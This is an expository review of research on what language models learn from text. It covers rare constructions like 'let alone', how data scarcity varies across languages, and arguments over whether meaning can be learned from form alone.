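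Networks can learn the wording of patterns like "let alone" and "mile upon mile" from child-scale text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, hid one word at a time and recorded the probability a network gave the missing word. GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, gave "let" and "alone" about 94 percent on average when the other word was visible. In phrases like "mile upon mile", it gave the matching noun an average of 81 percent, even though none of the test phrases was in its training text.

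But it gave "much" and "less" probabilities of only 62 and 52 percent in sentences where "much less" means "let alone". Its training text contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times. Most uses of "much less" are ordinary comparisons ("John worked much less than Mary"), and Rozner and colleagues estimate that only about 100 have the "let alone" meaning. A learner may get better evidence from a phrase that nearly always means one thing than from a more common phrase with several uses.

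The same network had trouble with idioms, which can be literal or figurative depending on the context. Rozner and colleagues' measure ranked the figurative use above the literal one 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With the larger version of RoBERTa, it did so 69 percent of the time. Rozner and colleagues think that idioms have to be learned one by one, from exposure.

*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested form and meaning separately. The researchers trained two networks on 100 million words that included fewer than 300 examples of "let alone". They then checked whether a change that is fine with "and" made a sentence worse with "let alone". An item counted as correct only if the network got it right both as written and with the two colours swapped, so guessing would score 25 percent.

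| What the test changed | Example with "let alone" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Join two full clauses | *I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone I couldn't lift the red crate. | 88.1 |
| Move the phrase to the front | *It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift. | 96.5 |
| Remove the negative | *I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate. | 98.6 |
| Contradict the meaning | I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate. The blue crate is heavier than the red crate. | 4.9 |

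On two changes that English allows with "let alone", such as "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone lift the red crate", the networks scored 31 and 38 percent, fairly close to the 25 percent expected if "let alone" makes no difference. So they did not simply penalize unusual sentences with "let alone". They still learned the restrictions on form when Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues removed "let alone" and related phrases from the training text.

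The 4.9 percent score on meaning is far below chance, but it doesn't show that the networks learned the phrase's meaning backwards. If "let alone" made a network slightly more likely to call the red crate heavier, whichever crate came first, the network would get one order right and the other wrong every time, and score zero. The measured preferences were also close to zero, which suggests that the networks hadn't learned to tell which crate was heavier. GPT-4.1 got 94 percent on the same material, but it was tested with a written question rather than by measuring its probabilities.

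### Which models learn the meaning?

The crates make the test harder than it needs to be because nothing about red and blue suggests a scale. A network might understand "let alone" in ordinary sentences and still fail. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) therefore used sentences comparing things that differ in an obvious way, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." They tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind".

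After each sentence comes either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder". A model could prefer the first just from knowing about rocks. So, with S for surprisal, they calculated

preference = S(implausible sentence) − S(plausible sentence)

twice, once after "let alone" and once after the same sentence with "or". If the preference is stronger after "let alone", the construction itself has made a difference, and the model passes. Guessing would score 50 percent.

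With one exception, models with fewer than about 400 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) generally scored at or below chance, however much text they had learned from. Most larger models did better than chance, and a few models as small as 400 million parameters scored above 90 percent. When Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues considered size, amount of text and type of network together, only size reliably predicted the score.

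So when small networks fail despite plenty of training text, the obstacle seems to be the network rather than the text. The cause is harder to identify when models are trained on only as much text as a child might encounter. Every model trained on that amount failed the test of meaning, but such models are usually small too, and would probably have failed with more text. A large network trained on 100 million words would be more informative, if researchers could keep it from merely memorising them.

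The best performer was Pythia-12b, a base model with 12 billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. In those copies, knowledge of the constructions' form peaked early, and scores on BLiMP levelled off before scores on meaning rose above chance. When the model improved on meaning between one copy and the next, it also tended to improve on a test of physical relations between objects, with a correlation of 0.48. Improvements on form and on meaning were almost unrelated. The link with physical relations suggests that a model needs some knowledge of objects such as rocks before it can understand "let alone a huge one", though a correlation can't show which came first or whether either caused the other.

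Pythia-12b was also sensitive to the implied meaning of sentences that contradict common sense. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift. The construction still shifted the model's probabilities toward this meaning, an effect it could not have learned from facts about rocks. Two smaller models that did well overall relied more on plausibility.

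Passing this test is a modest achievement, because any shift in the right direction counts. A model could score 90 percent and, even when the text states the opposite, still usually favour the answer that tiny rocks are easier to lift. A reader who suspected a slip of the tongue could sensibly do the same, but it means the test measures sensitivity to the construction more than full understanding of it.

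The Pile, the large collection of text on which Pythia-12b trained, has 2,874 examples of "let alone" per billion tokens, about the same rate as the child-scale text. At that rate, 100 billion tokens contain almost 290,000 examples, compared with fewer than 300 in 100 million words. Most linguists who study constructions believe that people learn form and meaning together. If so, these models learn differently from people, but the tests of form and meaning differ so much that the gap between the scores is only a rough guide. It would also help to know at what age children understand "let alone", since five-year-olds rarely need it.

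### Can a model learn constructions that people don't have?

The tests so far check whether a model has learned patterns that linguists already recognise, so they cannot reveal patterns that a model has learned and people have not. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for such patterns.

Dunn and Eida gave GPT-4 sets of six sentences that all used the same basic construction, such as the passive. They asked it to pick the three that belonged to an invented category, such as the "Reverted Focus construction", and gave one more sentence as an example of that category. GPT-4's choices were 90 to 95 percent consistent, though they should have varied with the invented name and the example if it had no real basis for choosing. For instance, it separated "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters" from a sentence that describes pressure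 for change as "driven by the wish of women", although both are ordinary passives. A second experiment, based on models' internal representations of the sentences, also found distinctions that linguists do not make.

The consistency figures are hard to interpret without knowing what random sorting would score. Six sentences make 15 pairs, so 100 prompts give 1,500 pairings. If each prompt draws its six sentences at random from a set of 100, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and most of the pairs that appear will appear only once. A pair that appears once cannot be sorted inconsistently, so if such pairs count towards the total, random sorting would also look very consistent.

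GPT-4 also had little choice but to divide the sentences somehow. It may have sorted them by topic, length or formality, none of which would be a mistake about grammar. So this is fairly weak evidence that GPT-4 has learned false constructions. It is much stronger evidence of a problem with the method, because a linguist who had proposed one of these invented categories could have run the experiment and found apparent support for it. Dunn and Eida are right that tests of this kind need a possible result that would count against the linguist's proposal.

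Text is full of regularities that have nothing to do with grammar, such as the phrases typical of weather reports, and learning them all helps a network predict text. Speakers notice many of these regularities too, but don't treat a sentence that breaks them as bad English.

### Is web text responsible for the success?

High scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are poor evidence of what web text alone can teach, because these models also learned from other sources. Developers of leading models also train them with pictures, text written by other models, people's judgments of answers, and rewards for solving problems. Any of these could have contributed to the scores.

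Training after pretraining can make a large difference to a model's overall ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose base models predicted text about equally well. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from training with rewards. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar effect in models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason step by step, scores at a fixed level of text prediction still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall.

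These indexes mostly measure skills like mathematics and programming, so the gains may have little to do with grammar. GPT-2 had no post-training and still got 95 percent of the island pairs right. GPT-5.4's base model may well have already learned all four rules in PoSH-Bench. Anyone with access to both the base and post-trained versions could easily check by running them on the same pairs and comparing their probabilities.

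Base models with public training text are the better test for now. The training text of Pythia and of Olmo 3, a newer open model, is searchable, so Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues could count the constructions in it. Researchers can also check whether it contains the test sentences or a linguist's explanation of them. Pythia's training text, the Pile, dates from 2020, before chatbot writing had filled much of the web. Pythia-12b's success with "let alone" is therefore good evidence that text alone can teach at least part of the meaning of a rare construction.

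### Learning more from the same text

A model's failure may also be weak evidence about what the text can teach, since a better learner might succeed with the same text. One way to track how well base models learn, without the effects of post-training, is to measure how well they predict unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, or average surprisal per token, for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed in December with Anthropic's record. The values fall over time in both records.

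*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

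The models are clearly getting better at prediction, but the record doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better learning and how much from better or more plentiful text, because OpenAI kept the test text the same but not necessarily the training text. gw (2026), in the forum post *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation for the sudden change, in which OpenAI struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a possible flaw in the older figures, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Surprisal per token is hard to compare when the tokens differ.

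Another limitation is that the models were predicting computer code from OpenAI's own projects, which has its own grammar and rarely uses "let alone". Ivanov's estimate for open models hardly changed when he measured prediction on web text instead, so prediction of code and web text may improve together. But even a perfect measure of average prediction on English would reveal almost nothing about rare constructions. If "let alone" appears three times per million tokens, a model that saved 10 bits of surprisal on every occurrence would lower its average by 0.00003 bits per token. OpenAI's models recently improved by more than 7,000 times that amount in a single year, again assuming natural logarithms.

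Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of the text from that of the learner more directly. They trained small models on combinations of published methods for building and training models and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the oldest method to the newest, with the text held constant, reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 3.7, while switching from the oldest text to the newest, with the method held constant, reduced it by a factor of 12.

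The first figure shows that better methods can get the same results from the same text with less computing, which is not quite the same as needing fewer words. The second gives some support to Rogers's argument for choosing training text more carefully, because much of the improvement in public collections came from better filtering of web pages. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and bad pages.

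## Is there enough text for languages other than English?

Almost all the experiments so far have used English, which has more text on the web than any other language. For most of the world's more than 7,000 languages, researchers have found fewer words of text than a child hears by age five.

### How much text each language has

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation whose copies of web pages supply much of the text in public training collections. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6 percent of the pages in the organisation's July 2026 crawl, Turkish of 1.3 percent, and Persian and Arabic of about 0.7 percent each.

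The table's slightly different shares come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which lists them beside each language's share of the world's speakers. The word counts come from *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a collection built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. FineWeb2 has no English, so the English word count is an estimate for its companion collection, FineWeb, from EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*.

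| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | about 11.5 trillion |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 589 billion |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 262 billion |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 544 billion |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 331 billion |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 262 billion |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 221 billion |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 33 billion |

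The first seven languages account for about 74 percent of the pages, and only English has trillions of words. The word counts probably overstate its lead, because Penedo and colleagues removed repeated pages across all the snapshots in FineWeb2, whereas the English collection can contain the same page once per snapshot. The shares also depend on which pages the crawler visits, and Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English.

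A language with a small share of web text can still have a lot of it. Persian has nearly 40 billion words in FineWeb2, more than 600 times the highest estimate of what a child hears by age five. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that Persian is short of labelled examples and good tests, not text. In FineWeb2, 21 languages have more than the 30 billion words that RoBERTa learned from, and around 55 have more than a billion. English networks were still learning facts and common sense at those sizes, so by that rough standard "web-scale" describes a few dozen languages. The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages these are, since Dutch has more than six times as many words as Hindi despite having far fewer speakers.

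Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) give the best count for smaller languages in *Goldfish*. They merged several public collections and dropped languages whose only text was the Bible. They measured text by the size of its English equivalent, because some scripts take more storage (Khmer needs 3.9 times as many bytes as English for the same content). They then trained a separate model for each language and amount of text. The last column shows how their English models continued "Goldfish are".

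| English-equivalent tokens | Languages with that much text | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 350 | "a few years of the most of the most" |
| 2 million | 288 | "a great way to the best way" |
| 20 million | 166 | "a great way to get your fish in the wild" |
| 200 million | 83 | "a species of fish that are found in the sea" |

The models for the two smallest amounts also had fewer parameters, so text was not the only difference. (The last continuation is good English, but goldfish live in fresh water.)

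A token here is a little less than a word, so between 83 and 166 languages have at least 100 million words of text, between 166 and 288 have at least 10 million, and roughly 350 have at least one million. A child hears 10 million words or more by the age of five. This means that in more than 95 percent of languages, a five-year-old has heard more words than Chang and colleagues could find in writing. The web has about 200,000 times as much English as even the most talked-to child hears.

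Text suitable for children is scarcer still. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, collected it for 45 languages, partly to extend the BabyLM challenge beyond English. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have one million. Where there was too little text for children, they added film subtitles and other text. Russian is in the lowest tier, alongside Balinese and isiZulu, so the tiers reflect how much text researchers have gathered more than how much exists. Bazin and colleagues add that some of the 45 collections are almost entirely transcribed speech while others contain almost none, which makes scores hard to compare between languages.

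### Bibles, encyclopedias and machines

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70 percent of the combinations, over half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) describes a similar pattern in a different collection. There, 1,329 of 1,572 languages had at least 100,000 tokens, largely because of Bible translations, but only 252 had 1.5 million.

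The search method may exaggerate how much of the web text in small languages comes from the Bible. Penedo and colleagues sorted pages by language using a program trained to recognise many small languages from Bible text, often the only clean text available, so it may be best at finding more Bible text. Common Crawl's own detector recognises only 160 languages, so it is not a substitute.

Sorting errors also inflate the counts. When a small language has a large relative, pages in the larger language can make up over 90 percent of what the program assigns to the smaller one. Penedo and colleagues filtered out many such pages, but their 80 largest collections still include 506 million words labeled as Middle High German, which people stopped speaking around 1500. Most of this text is probably mislabeled, since it is twice as much as they found for Amharic, which has tens of millions of speakers.

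A Bible translation has plenty of stories and commands but little everyday conversation, and it may carry over sentence patterns from the original. Even in English, "wanna" hardly ever appears in Wikipedia. If most of the available text in a language comes from scripture and an encyclopedia, it is likely to have many gaps of this kind.

Arabic has the same problem on a larger scale. FineWeb2 has 33 billion words of Standard Arabic, the language of news and books, but only 844 million of Moroccan Arabic and 345 million of Egyptian Arabic, the dialects children in those countries learn at home.

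Machine-written text could narrow the range further. Jumelet and colleagues left out stories written by language models because earlier studies had found fewer rare words and less varied sentence structures in such text. A learner that needs examples of rare constructions needs this variety most. It is unclear how much of the text in small languages is machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text has grown faster in English than in other languages, with a recent difference of 6 percentage points a year. But its estimate combines all the other languages, and its detector works better in some than in others.

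### Borrowing from larger languages

A model trained on several languages may need less text in each. Languages that share a script can share tokens. English "national" and Dutch "nationaal" both contain "nation", so a model can use what it learns about that piece in one language when it processes the other. Related languages often have similar word order. Even unrelated languages describe the same world, so a fact learned from English may help a model predict a sentence in isiZulu. BabyLM's organisers considered these similarities when they chose the languages for the multilingual track. Dutch is close to English and shares its script, while Chinese is distant from both and has a different script.

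Training one model on several languages also has a drawback, because the languages have to share its vocabulary. Jumelet and colleagues' multilingual model had 32,768 different tokens for 45 languages, while each of their single-language models had 8,192 tokens for one language.

Training on several languages together has brought only small gains in basic grammar. The main test, MultiBLiMP, uses minimal pairs in many languages to check whether models prefer verbs that agree with their subjects. Jumelet and colleagues' single-language models generally beat their multilingual one, except in four languages from the lowest tier, where the multilingual model did slightly better. They also found that adding 100 million words of English to 100 million words of another language hardly changed the agreement scores.

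These comparisons had little chance of showing a benefit from transfer. The multilingual model trained on its text once, while the single-language models trained on theirs ten times. Jumelet and colleagues added English only to languages that already had 100 million words, although English networks learn agreement almost fully from the first 10 million. Transfer should help most with languages that have only a million words or with rarer constructions, but MultiBLiMP has no pairs that test islands or the question rule.

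The scores suggest that a million words is often too little. Single-language models trained on that much text scored 58.5 percent in Russian and 59.0 percent in Czech, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most models trained on 100 million words scored above 80. But the Basque model scored 94.5 percent with 10 million words, slightly more than the French model with 100 million, so grammatical agreement must be easier to learn in some languages, or at least easier to test.

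Chang and colleagues' single-language models averaged 78.8 percent on MultiBLiMP across 74 languages. Two multilingual models with about eight times as many parameters, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, averaged 78.0 and 77.4 percent. Some older multilingual models were bad at predicting text. In 20 of 46 languages, BLOOM, with 7 billion parameters, did worse than a program that looked only at the previous token. BLOOM's training text included only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a Ghanaian language with 8 million native speakers. That is roughly 14,000 words, or about what a child hears in half a day.

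Knowledge seems to transfer between languages better than grammar. A model can learn facts from text in a large language, but it still has to learn a small language's verb endings from text in that language. Adding English improved most languages' scores on sorting texts by topic and on recalling facts. On Belebele, a reading test, Jumelet and colleagues' models did little better than guessing, while Qwen3-0.6B, a small Chinese model trained on far more text, did substantially better in every language they compared. Some of that advantage may also come from having more text in those languages. Still, the result fits what happened in English, where networks learned grammar early and facts late.

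The largest model in either comparison has 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the leading systems of 2026 may do considerably better in languages with little text.

### A grammar book in the prompt

A model can also learn about a language after training, from material in its prompt. In an experiment published in 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models reference material on Kalamang and asked them to translate between it and English. Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua that was absent from the models' training text. The available material includes a 500-page grammar with over 1,000 translated examples, a dictionary of over 3,000 entries, and over 3,000 other translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that models could learn to translate from a grammar book alone.

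*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tests which part of the book helps a model translate. The researchers separated the grammar's explanations from its translated examples and scored the results with chrF++, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the letters and words of a translation match a correct one. Adding the explanations to a prompt that already had the translated examples raised the score by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English. Neither change was statistically significant. Removing the translated examples lowered the score by up to 8 points.

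So the models learned mainly from examples, as children do, and little from explanations, which toddlers don't get. But each example came with an English translation, which a child learning Kalamang doesn't get either. An average translation score can also miss what the explanations taught, because a chapter on a rare construction could teach the model that construction perfectly without noticeably changing the score.

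Even at ten words each, 4,000 sentences come to only 40,000 words, which a child might hear in a day or two. A model can do something useful with so little text only because it has already learned other languages from trillions of tokens.

### What does a child have instead of English?

If a model can learn a small language only with help from English, then the text in that language was not enough for that model. A child can learn the same language without knowing another one. This seems to support the poverty of the stimulus, because the model needs a head start that the child must get from something other than English.

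The benefit from English is only weak evidence that the model lacked grammatical knowledge, because English also gives it knowledge of the world. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's proposed test could help separate these two kinds of knowledge, using Kalamang as the real language and providing an equally long grammar book and set of examples for the invented one.

The other reason is the amount of text. A network that fails after training on a million written words has had at most a tenth as many words as a child hears by age five, often in a style nobody uses with children. A fairer test would give it 10 million words of transcribed conversation, which would take about 1,100 hours of recordings at 150 words a minute. Mortazavi and colleagues mention Persian speech collections with hundreds or thousands of hours, but few small languages have anything comparable.

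Languages without a written tradition have almost no text beyond what linguists and missionaries have written down, yet children learn them as readily as any other. Web text represents signed languages even less well. Signers use their hands, their faces and the space around them at the same time, and no system for writing this down is in everyday use. Linguists often transcribe signs as English words in capitals, which leaves out much of the grammar. Deaf children whose parents sign learn these languages from birth, but a model would have to learn them from video.

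## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Grammar largely concerns which words go together, so text plausibly contains what a learner needs. Meaning seems different because it connects words with things outside text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Their argument starts from a definition. They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, a form. Meaning is then a relation between forms and purposes:

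M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent it can evoke. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

A second relation links each expression to its conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it. Listeners start from the conventional meaning and use the situation to infer the speaker's intent. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that neither relation can be learned from text alone.

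### The octopus on the cable

Their best-known argument is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

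The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are, but B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so the octopus does too. A is satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

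Bender and Koller add two simpler tests. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on the code's inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit both tests are ridiculous. The models would fail because their training data never connected the code with its results or the words with the pictures.

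They argue that more text would not help. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges.

### Does "not in the data" mean "not learnable"?

Text contains no intents or physical objects, but a learner can sometimes infer things that are missing from its data if they leave traces there. For example, ordinary text doesn't mark phrase structure, yet networks learn patterns of agreement that depend on it. The argument about memorising would also rule out learning grammar from text, since English has infinitely many sentences, yet networks learn a good deal of its grammar without memorising them all.

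Bender and Koller accept that form alone might teach syntax, and that models learn a "reflection" of meaning, such as which words are similar. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of meaning that reflection includes. They also say that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as programs trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

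Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that if intents affect what people write, a model can learn those effects. They ask what would happen if the octopus had tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read all the web's text for twenty years. It might then have plenty to say about bears and sticks. When Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, so the bear is no longer a good example of what a machine will get wrong. (Their post-training makes them an imperfect test of text alone, but the web has a lot of advice about bears.)

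Sahlgren and Carlsson's title refers to the fallacy of treating understanding as a single thing. Understanding the word "door" can mean using it properly in sentences, pointing to a door, or realising that a person with an armful of boxes who shouts "Door!" wants help. Understanding an instruction like "perform a backflip" might also include being able to try it. Text can teach someone to use words properly, but it cannot give them the motor skills for a backflip. Sahlgren and Carlsson also object that if understanding meant recovering intents, a scripted program for booking restaurant tables, which sorts replies into a few intents, would understand language better than a model with near-human reading comprehension.

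They grant that a text-only model could not recognise a bear, so that part of the octopus argument still holds. The same problem would arise with a mirror-image world whose inhabitants wrote exactly the same texts as we do. Their word "left" would refer to what we call right, and a learner could not tell from reading which world the texts came from. The learner would still know that left is the opposite of right and that most people write with their right hand, and a single look at the world would show which side is which. Left and right are a favourable case, though, because only that one fact is missing, and nobody has shown that the rest of the vocabulary could be learned with so little information from outside the text.

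Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers of about a year and a half learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which may be able to make up for the lack of social interaction by training on far more text than a person could read.

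### Borrowed reference and inferential roles

Some philosophers think a model's words can refer to things the model has never encountered. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use and not only on what is in the speaker's head. Someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false still refers to him when she uses his name, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A model's training text comes from the same community, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's "Peano" may refer to him too.

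The main objection is that borrowing a word requires an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, required speakers to intend to use a name as others do. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design serves in place of this intention, since developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp rejects the requirement, because children and people who repeat a name involuntarily seem to refer without it. Both replies work better for existing names than for new ones. Models can also name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn in keyboard characters, and they cannot have inherited those names.

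In 2026 Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy published a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They argued from the opposing, internalist position, which holds that meaning lies in the speaker's mind rather than in links between words and the world.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument doesn't show how much a model can learn from text. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. If reference requires so little knowledge, a model's words can refer even if it has learned little from its text, and most people would want more than reference before saying that a model understands.

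Another view explains meaning without reference. It holds that a word's meaning is its inferential role, roughly what sentences containing it imply and what implies them. Millière and Buckner credit Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill with applying this idea to language models in 2022. "Justice" refers to no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing at all, yet both are meaningful because of their connections with other concepts. Text contains plenty of evidence about such connections, so this theory is the most favourable to learning meaning from text.

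The theory that a word's meaning depends on its connections to other words has well-known problems. If the meaning depends on all of those connections, changing one belief might change the meaning of every word. The philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory also includes connections with perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. And a model that has learned which words tend to occur together may not have learned which inferences are correct. Researchers can partly test this objection by checking whether the probabilities of texts can be used to work out which sentences follow from others.

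### What a learner can get from assertions

One reply to Bender and Koller's Java example is that real code does contain some results. Programmers write tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. Most assertions in working code are true, so a learner could use them to learn what the code means. Bender and Koller answered that the learner would already need to know how to interpret tests.

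Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much assertions could teach an ideal learner. Their learner can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. This is a generous substitute for unlimited text. The learner must use the answers to give each expression a label. A second program, which cannot ask questions, must then be able to use the labels to decide whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

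The learner can always give expressions with the same value the same label if every expression keeps one value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's place in the list as the label. The search stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "4+4", so they get the same label without the learner having to know what eight is.

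The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of programming languages, each with its own secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number *n* and a function that returns True if *n* is less than *m*. If *m* is infinite, the function is always equivalent to True, so the learner gets the answer "yes" every time it checks whether the two are equivalent. It has to stop checking at some point, so suppose the largest *n* it has checked is 1,000. A language with *m* = 1,001 would have given the same answers, so the learner produces the same labels for both languages. Those labels must be wrong for one of them, because in the second language the function returns False when *n* is 1,001 or more.

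The learner in Gold's theorem fails for the same reason, and that theorem is only about grammar, so the result is weaker evidence about grounding than it first appears. Showing the learner the programs' output would not help either, because each run gives the same True or False as a question would, and the learner would still need someone to tell it *m*.

The standard is also very strict, since one mistake anywhere counts as failure. If *n* never went above a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough to find where the answers change. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder to understand than code. English has many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "she" and "that one", but this doesn't show that it contains anything like the secret number.

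### Reading entailment off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat." Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a model that assigns every text its true probability contains the information needed to identify entailment, if the writers of those texts follow certain principles.

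The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is as likely to continue with "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, since both are certainly true. But someone who has said "I have a cat" is less likely to continue with "I have two cats" than to repeat the first sentence, because some of these speakers have only one cat. So *x* entails *y* exactly when *y* is as likely to follow *x* as a repetition of *x* is.

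Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes speakers who balance information against effort. The probability of a text rises with the information it gives the listener and falls with its length or complexity. Such speakers rarely state what they have already implied. With $ for the end of the text, the test is

score = log P(*xy*) − log P(*x*$) − log P(*yy*) + log P(*y*$)

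The first two terms measure how likely the speaker is to go on to *y* after *x*, compared with stopping there. The last two subtract the same comparison for *y* after *y*, where the second *y* is certainly redundant. A score of zero means that *y* is exactly as redundant after *x* as after itself, so *x* entails *y*. (An erratum adds that the score can also be near zero when the sentences almost contradict each other.)

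Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences to test pairs of four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ to test pairs of ten-word sentences. A web of 500 billion sentences would be 50 times larger than necessary for the first but 200,000 times too small for the second. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, so it may need far less text. But the test also uses P(*yy*), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row, and training does little to make a model's estimates of such rare events accurate.

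They also prove, more generally, that if differences in meaning always affect the probability of some text, then in principle the probabilities determine every relation between the meanings of sentences. This directly challenges the idea that form has too little to do with meaning. But the proof gives no method for recovering these relations, and there might not be one that a computer could carry out. The theorems also cover only relations between sentences, so a learner that knew every entailment in English could still fail to connect words to things in the world, such as jumping dogs.

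Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with several collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. The score identified entailment well above chance, and better models generally did better on the broad collections. On those collections, however, entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicted, so a high score indicated entailment instead of a low one. For sentences about "and" and "or", the direction the theory predicted worked better.

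This is probably because people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that followed from the five before them, and found that they made up at least 0.24 percent of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88 percent in a collection of news articles. By their reasoning, writers who always avoided redundancy would write such a sentence at most once in about 22,000. Some of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained of a lemon in the beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up an argument.

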